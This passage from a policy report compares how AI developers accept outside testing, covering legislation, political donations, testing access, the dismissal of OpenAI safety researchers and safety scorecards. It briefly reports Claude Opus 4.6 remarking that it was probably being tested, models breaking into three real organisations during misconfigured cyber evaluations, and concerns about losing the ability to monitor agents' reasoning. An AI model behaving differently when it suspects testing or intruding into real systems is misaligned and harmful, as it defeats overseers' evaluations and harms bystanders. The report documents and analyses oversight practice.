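After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave the outside investigators two days on its premises and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. OpenAI has since given Apollo four months and Transluce a shorter engagement, and both are clear improvements. A law could set a minimum time, and the early checkpoints Zuckerberg proposed would limit the delay.

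### Legal protection and a single national rule

Some developers want something in return for accepting scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, asked California to accept a federal agreement or the EU code in place of state requirements. Legal protection can encourage developers to be candid, because a candid report could otherwise help someone sue them. But if passing an assessment also protects a developer in court, it has even more reason to look for a lenient assessor. Anthropic's June framework rejected such protection.

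CNBC reported that Newsom signed two California bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors. The descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405. It is unclear whether SB 813 kept its protection for certified developers in lawsuits. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments but that California could help in the meantime.

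OpenAI has argued most consistently for a single national standard, because separate state rules can make a company repeat much the same test. That is a good argument if the national test is at least as thorough as the state tests it replaces, but a weaker test would reduce public scrutiny of developers. Anthropic also sought uniformity in its October draft, but Amodei has since accepted stricter state rules in most areas.

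### What the other four have disclosed

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have disclosed much less about their conditions. Google and Meta gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a study it published in May 2026, so they will accept deep access at least occasionally. xAI has given METR access and free computing credit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google and Microsoft helped found, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it.

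| Developer | Outside testing it has accepted | Conditions on the test | State rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded METR team, other evaluators, CAISI, EU code | Narrow redactions for METR; approval for the lowest tier | Wants a federal minimum that states can exceed |
| OpenAI | Four embedded assessors, CAISI, EU code | Agreed scope, approved staff, redactions | Wants a national standard; accepts matching state laws |
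| Google | CAISI, EU code, METR's study | Unclear | Opposes the Massachusetts evaluations |
| Meta | Private testers it chooses, METR's study | No fixed review timetable | Opposed SB 1047; otherwise unclear |
| Microsoft | CAISI, UK AISI, EU code | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | CAISI, EU code's safety chapter, access for METR | Unclear | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |

### One dangerous model under five sets of rules

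Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March an outside tester concludes that, even with its safeguards on, the model can guide an unskilled criminal through an attack on a power grid that would cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody knows of anyone planning such an attack. The table applies each set of rules separately, as if both bills were law and the Illinois audits had begun.

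| Rules | Who finds out first | When officials learn | When the public learns | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | CAISI and the developer | At once, through CAISI | Possibly never | The developer |
| EU code | The tester and the developer | By 15 March; full report up to 15 business days later | When the evaluator or developer publishes | The developer; the Commission, using its powers under the AI Act |
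| Illinois SB 315 | The tester and the developer | Possibly not until after the next yearly audit | Possibly not until after the next yearly audit | The developer |
| Anthropic's October draft | The tester and the developer | By 4 March, if the tester considers the risk imminent | Unclear | The developer; a federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, the developer and the under secretary | 1 March, if the finding is in a regular report | By 31 March | The developer; the commerce secretary |

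Under the voluntary agreement, the developer could fix problems found in testing before launch. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and combined them with an attack on the model that worked about half the time. OpenAI said the collaboration produced real security improvements. If the developer wanted to launch anyway, only someone inside the company could stop it. OpenAI's safety and security committee has twice formally asked the company to delay a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's non-profit commitments.

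If a private tester had made the discovery, OpenAI's standard contract would have required the tester to get written approval before warning the public, because the model was still unreleased. METR's team at Anthropic could publish its conclusion without approval, though Anthropic might redact details that would help an attacker.

A signatory of the EU code would have to compare the finding with its own limits and hold the model back if it judged the risk unacceptable. If it judged the risk acceptable, the AI Office might not learn of the problem until launch day. The Commission could then seek to restrict or recall the model, but criminals might already have used it.

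In Illinois, the auditor might discover the finding in the developer's records months later. If the developer's framework prohibited releasing such a model, the attorney general could sue over the violation. If the framework allowed it, the release might not break any rule. The developer must also report serious incidents, but a worrying test result that has harmed nobody probably does not qualify.

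Under Anthropic's draft, a careful tester could decide that, without a known plot, the risk was not imminent and the tester had no duty to alert the Commerce Department. If the tester did alert the department on 4 March, the department would have 11 days before the launch to persuade a judge.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials the best chance of acting in time, because the commerce secretary could suspend the model without first going to court. If the secretary decided that the risk was not imminent, the ordinary procedure would be too slow, because the developer's response to the verifier would be due on 15 March, the day of the launch, and the verifier's opinion on it a week later.

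The example also assumes that an outsider tested the model before its release. Of the five sets of rules, only the EU code normally requires that, and a developer can decline to sign it.

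## Political spending and testing practice compared with stated support

Most external testing is voluntary, so what developers choose to do is evidence of how much they want it. They and their executives also spend money to influence who writes the laws. Each case below compares a company's public position with what it did and how it explained its actions. Conduct counts as consistent if it fits what the company was saying at the time, inconsistent if it doesn't, and unclear if the evidence allows either reading. For example, a promise made in September 2026 doesn't make a 2025 donation inconsistent.

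Political spending is harder than testing practice to compare with stated support. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes both corporate money and personal money from executives and investors, and the groups campaign on AI regulation in general, of which external testing is a small part.

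### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national approach to AI and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, according to the federal filings compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

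OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, says that the company had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also declares support for "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems", but doesn't mention outside testers or a legal duty. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (2026) reported Chris Lehane's explanation in February that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. Sam Altman planned no personal donations for the 2026 elections either, according to Mint's *'I would love to see money out of politics'* (2026).

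OpenAI is not on the tracker's list of the group's top donors, which runs to March 2026. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* described closer ties to the group than the company's post did. Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs its non-profit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he said OpenAI. Outsiders can't check because the non-profit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

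The Brockmans' 2025 gift was consistent with OpenAI's position at the time, because the company was asking Washington for protection from state AI laws and Leading the Future spent $10 million that year campaigning for the same protection. But the gift does not fit well with what OpenAI has said since September 2026. CNBC reported that Lehane told reporters that month he had met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to support its licensed verifiers, which is a stronger commitment than backing a yearly compliance audit. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending on at least 48 congressional races, and two of the candidates it funded said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" regulation of AI.

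The group has also supported a lawmaker who wants mandatory outside scrutiny. It backed Jay Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Seven weeks later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also preempt state audit laws, which may be why the group backed him. Still, the group's spending is poor evidence that it opposes external testing itself.

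Brockman did not give Leading the Future the second $25 million he had promised. The group had expected it in early 2026, but its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that quarter shows $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and nothing from the Brockmans. In June he told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become a distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Brockman's message was about the effect on colleagues, so it does not show that he changed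 his mind about regulation.

OpenAI's lobbying in Illinois is better evidence because the company did it in its own name. It first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew that support and endorsed SB 315, which includes a yearly audit, Transformer reported. Judging by the filings, OpenAI's corporate spending is consistent with its statements. It is unclear whether its president's money reflected the company's real preferences.

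### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the congressional primary of Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost in June. The $21.3 million includes money spent on his behalf, so less than that was spent against him, but Leading the Future's side did spend millions.

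The main committee's filings alone do not show this. As of 4 June, Transformer's tracker showed no direct election spending by the committee. The committee had instead given $10 million to each of two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules. These arrangements make it very hard to connect the Brockmans' gift to any particular advertisement.

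It is just as hard to tell what the campaign opposed. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act. By then the law required disclosure but no longer required an audit, so the group could accept it and still want to keep its author out of Congress, where he might have pushed for more.

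OpenAI had also expressed support for the signed RAISE Act. Its president's $25 million donation helped fund a network that worked to defeat the act's sponsor. This conflicts with the company's stated support only if his donation counts as the company's. OpenAI insists the gift was personal, which is legally accurate, but voters and legislators could still reasonably take it as a sign of what the company wants.

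The spending may also have had less effect than its opponents feared. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost in November, though the group had put most of its money behind likely winners.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Public First Action is a non-profit that favours AI safety rules, opposes federal preemption and has three allied super PACs. Many journalists interpreted the first gift as campaign money. Birnbaum wrote in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that it would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future.

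Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. It disclosed this only after a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that Anthropic announced the restriction on the July gift and extended it to state and local candidates.

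The restrictions matter less than they appear to. A non-profit of this type may spend on elections as long as that is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's first $20 million on public education, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections and stay under half. Without the gift, it would have to fund that much education from other sources before it could spend the same amount on elections.

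Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Several Anthropic employees together gave another $2.15 million in the same quarter. These gifts are personal, like the Brockmans', but here the executive and his company were publicly asking for the same thing.

Anthropic's donations are consistent with its calls for regulation, but they conflict with the draft bill it circulated in October, which would have preempted state laws on outside evaluation. At the time, the company was funding a group that opposes preemption. This is the clearest mismatch between spending and stated policy in this section that bears directly on external testing. Amodei's November principles, which would let states go further than Congress, are closer to the group's position.

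Even Public First Action began by campaigning on issues other than testing. Its first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety, and an affiliated super PAC promoted Senator Pete Ricketts's support for export controls on chips.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Musk

Meta openly spends corporate money on state elections, listing four political organisations through which it supports candidates who share its priorities. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta planned to put $45 million into one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million into a California committee. Brian Rice, a Meta vice-president, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz. A spokesperson said California's rules could "block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI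 policy candidates*.

This is consistent with Meta's opposition to SB 1047. It also does not contradict Zuckerberg's praise for independent evaluators, because he did not ask any legislature to require them.

Alphabet and Microsoft give to federal candidates of both parties through corporate committees, which reveals almost nothing about their views on testing. Elon Musk has given far more than anyone else, at least $276 million since July to help Republicans in the midterms, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). The money is his own, not xAI's. He has many reasons to want a Republican Congress, and nothing connects his donations to external testing.

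### Missed and late access in 2024 and 2025

Testing practice is more direct evidence, because a company either lets outsiders in or doesn't. Four early cases attracted criticism.

| Case | Earlier commitment | What happened | Company's explanation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2024 | At Bletchley, developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release | Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute had not been able to test most new models before release | Anthropic's Jack Clark said such testing was hard to put into practice; Meta's Nick Clegg objected to separate procedures in each country | Inconsistent, though nobody had signed a contract |
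| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | At Seoul, Google promised to be open about its safety work and any role for outsiders | Google released the model in March without a model card and published a short one three weeks later | The first release was experimental | Inconsistent on disclosure |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | In 2023 OpenAI promised independent testing before major releases | The Financial Times reported that some testers had days, where earlier models had allowed months | Automated tests had made the work more efficient | Unclear |
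| Grok 4, 2025 | xAI made the same promises at Seoul as Google | xAI released the model in July and published its model card in August | No clear public explanation | Inconsistent on disclosure |

A model card or system card only summarises tests, so a company that publishes no card may still have tested its model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But without a document, nobody outside the company could tell which tests it had run or whether an outsider had taken part. Sixty British parliamentarians made a similar complaint about Google in August 2025 and asked it to identify the government agencies and independent groups that test its models.

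Google's defence that the release was experimental is weak, because members of the public were already using the model. If a company could postpone its commitments by choosing a label, it would decide for itself when they began. The EU code avoids this problem by tying the duty to when a company places a model on the market.

The OpenAI case is harder to judge. OpenAI had spent six months or more testing GPT-4. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, which supports the report of shorter testing. But automation can shorten some tests, and OpenAI had never promised a minimum period.

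Access has improved since then, beginning with the institutes' joint tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models later in 2024. Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and obtained assessments from private firms, including Apollo Research. xAI and Microsoft now have agreements with CAISI, and Meta uses private testers.

### Outside tests of 2026 models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a tester given late access may be able to do little. Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's intentions without much more work and gave no formal assessment.

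Anthropic granted the access and published the awkward result, consistent with its commitments. But it allowed 12 days for the testing, well under the 20 business days that the EU code describes as appropriate for most tests.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI gave UK AISI a version with protections against cyber misuse switched off. This is consistent with OpenAI's promises. The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first customers got the model.

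It is unclear how much outside testing the newest models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI received before release. CAISI doesn't name the models it evaluates, so some of these companies may have kept their promises without any public sign of it.

In July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after discovering that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It later resumed the evaluations. Stopping tests that were harming bystanders is consistent with a commitment to safety, but outsiders could learn less about the models' cyber skills during the pause. In August Meta disclosed Irregular's misconfigured test of a Meta model, which supported the company's claim that it uses independent evaluators.

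### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, about three weeks after Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

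Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspects another motive, as he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

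The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. She too found the official reasons unconvincing.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources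 who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment.

The two sides may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. A researcher could give outside investigators more than company policy permits, believing that they need it. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the case against the researchers. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers say they received no written reasons. It is therefore unclear whether the dismissals conflicted with Altman's promise.

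Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. The company did not pull back entirely, since it named METR as one of its four assessors in November. The episode could affect remaining staff for longer. According to CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a frightened employee can withhold that help without breaking any agreement. A law could protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not protect them.

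### Scorecards

Independent scorecards try to make this comparison systematically. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, an expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. That edition did not grade Microsoft. The index's criteria have included whether outsiders test models before release and whether independent reviewers check the company's own evaluations.

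The grades also cover governance, present-day harms and plans for controlling far more capable systems, so a C+ is not a grade for external testing alone. The panel relies on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which penalises a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation. The December grades predate the agreements, incidents and embedded evaluators of 2026.

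*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang (not the OpenAI researcher) and colleagues, scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. The study left out xAI, which had not made the commitments. The scores depend on what companies disclose, and the pledge on outside testing was loose enough that a brief review could satisfy it.
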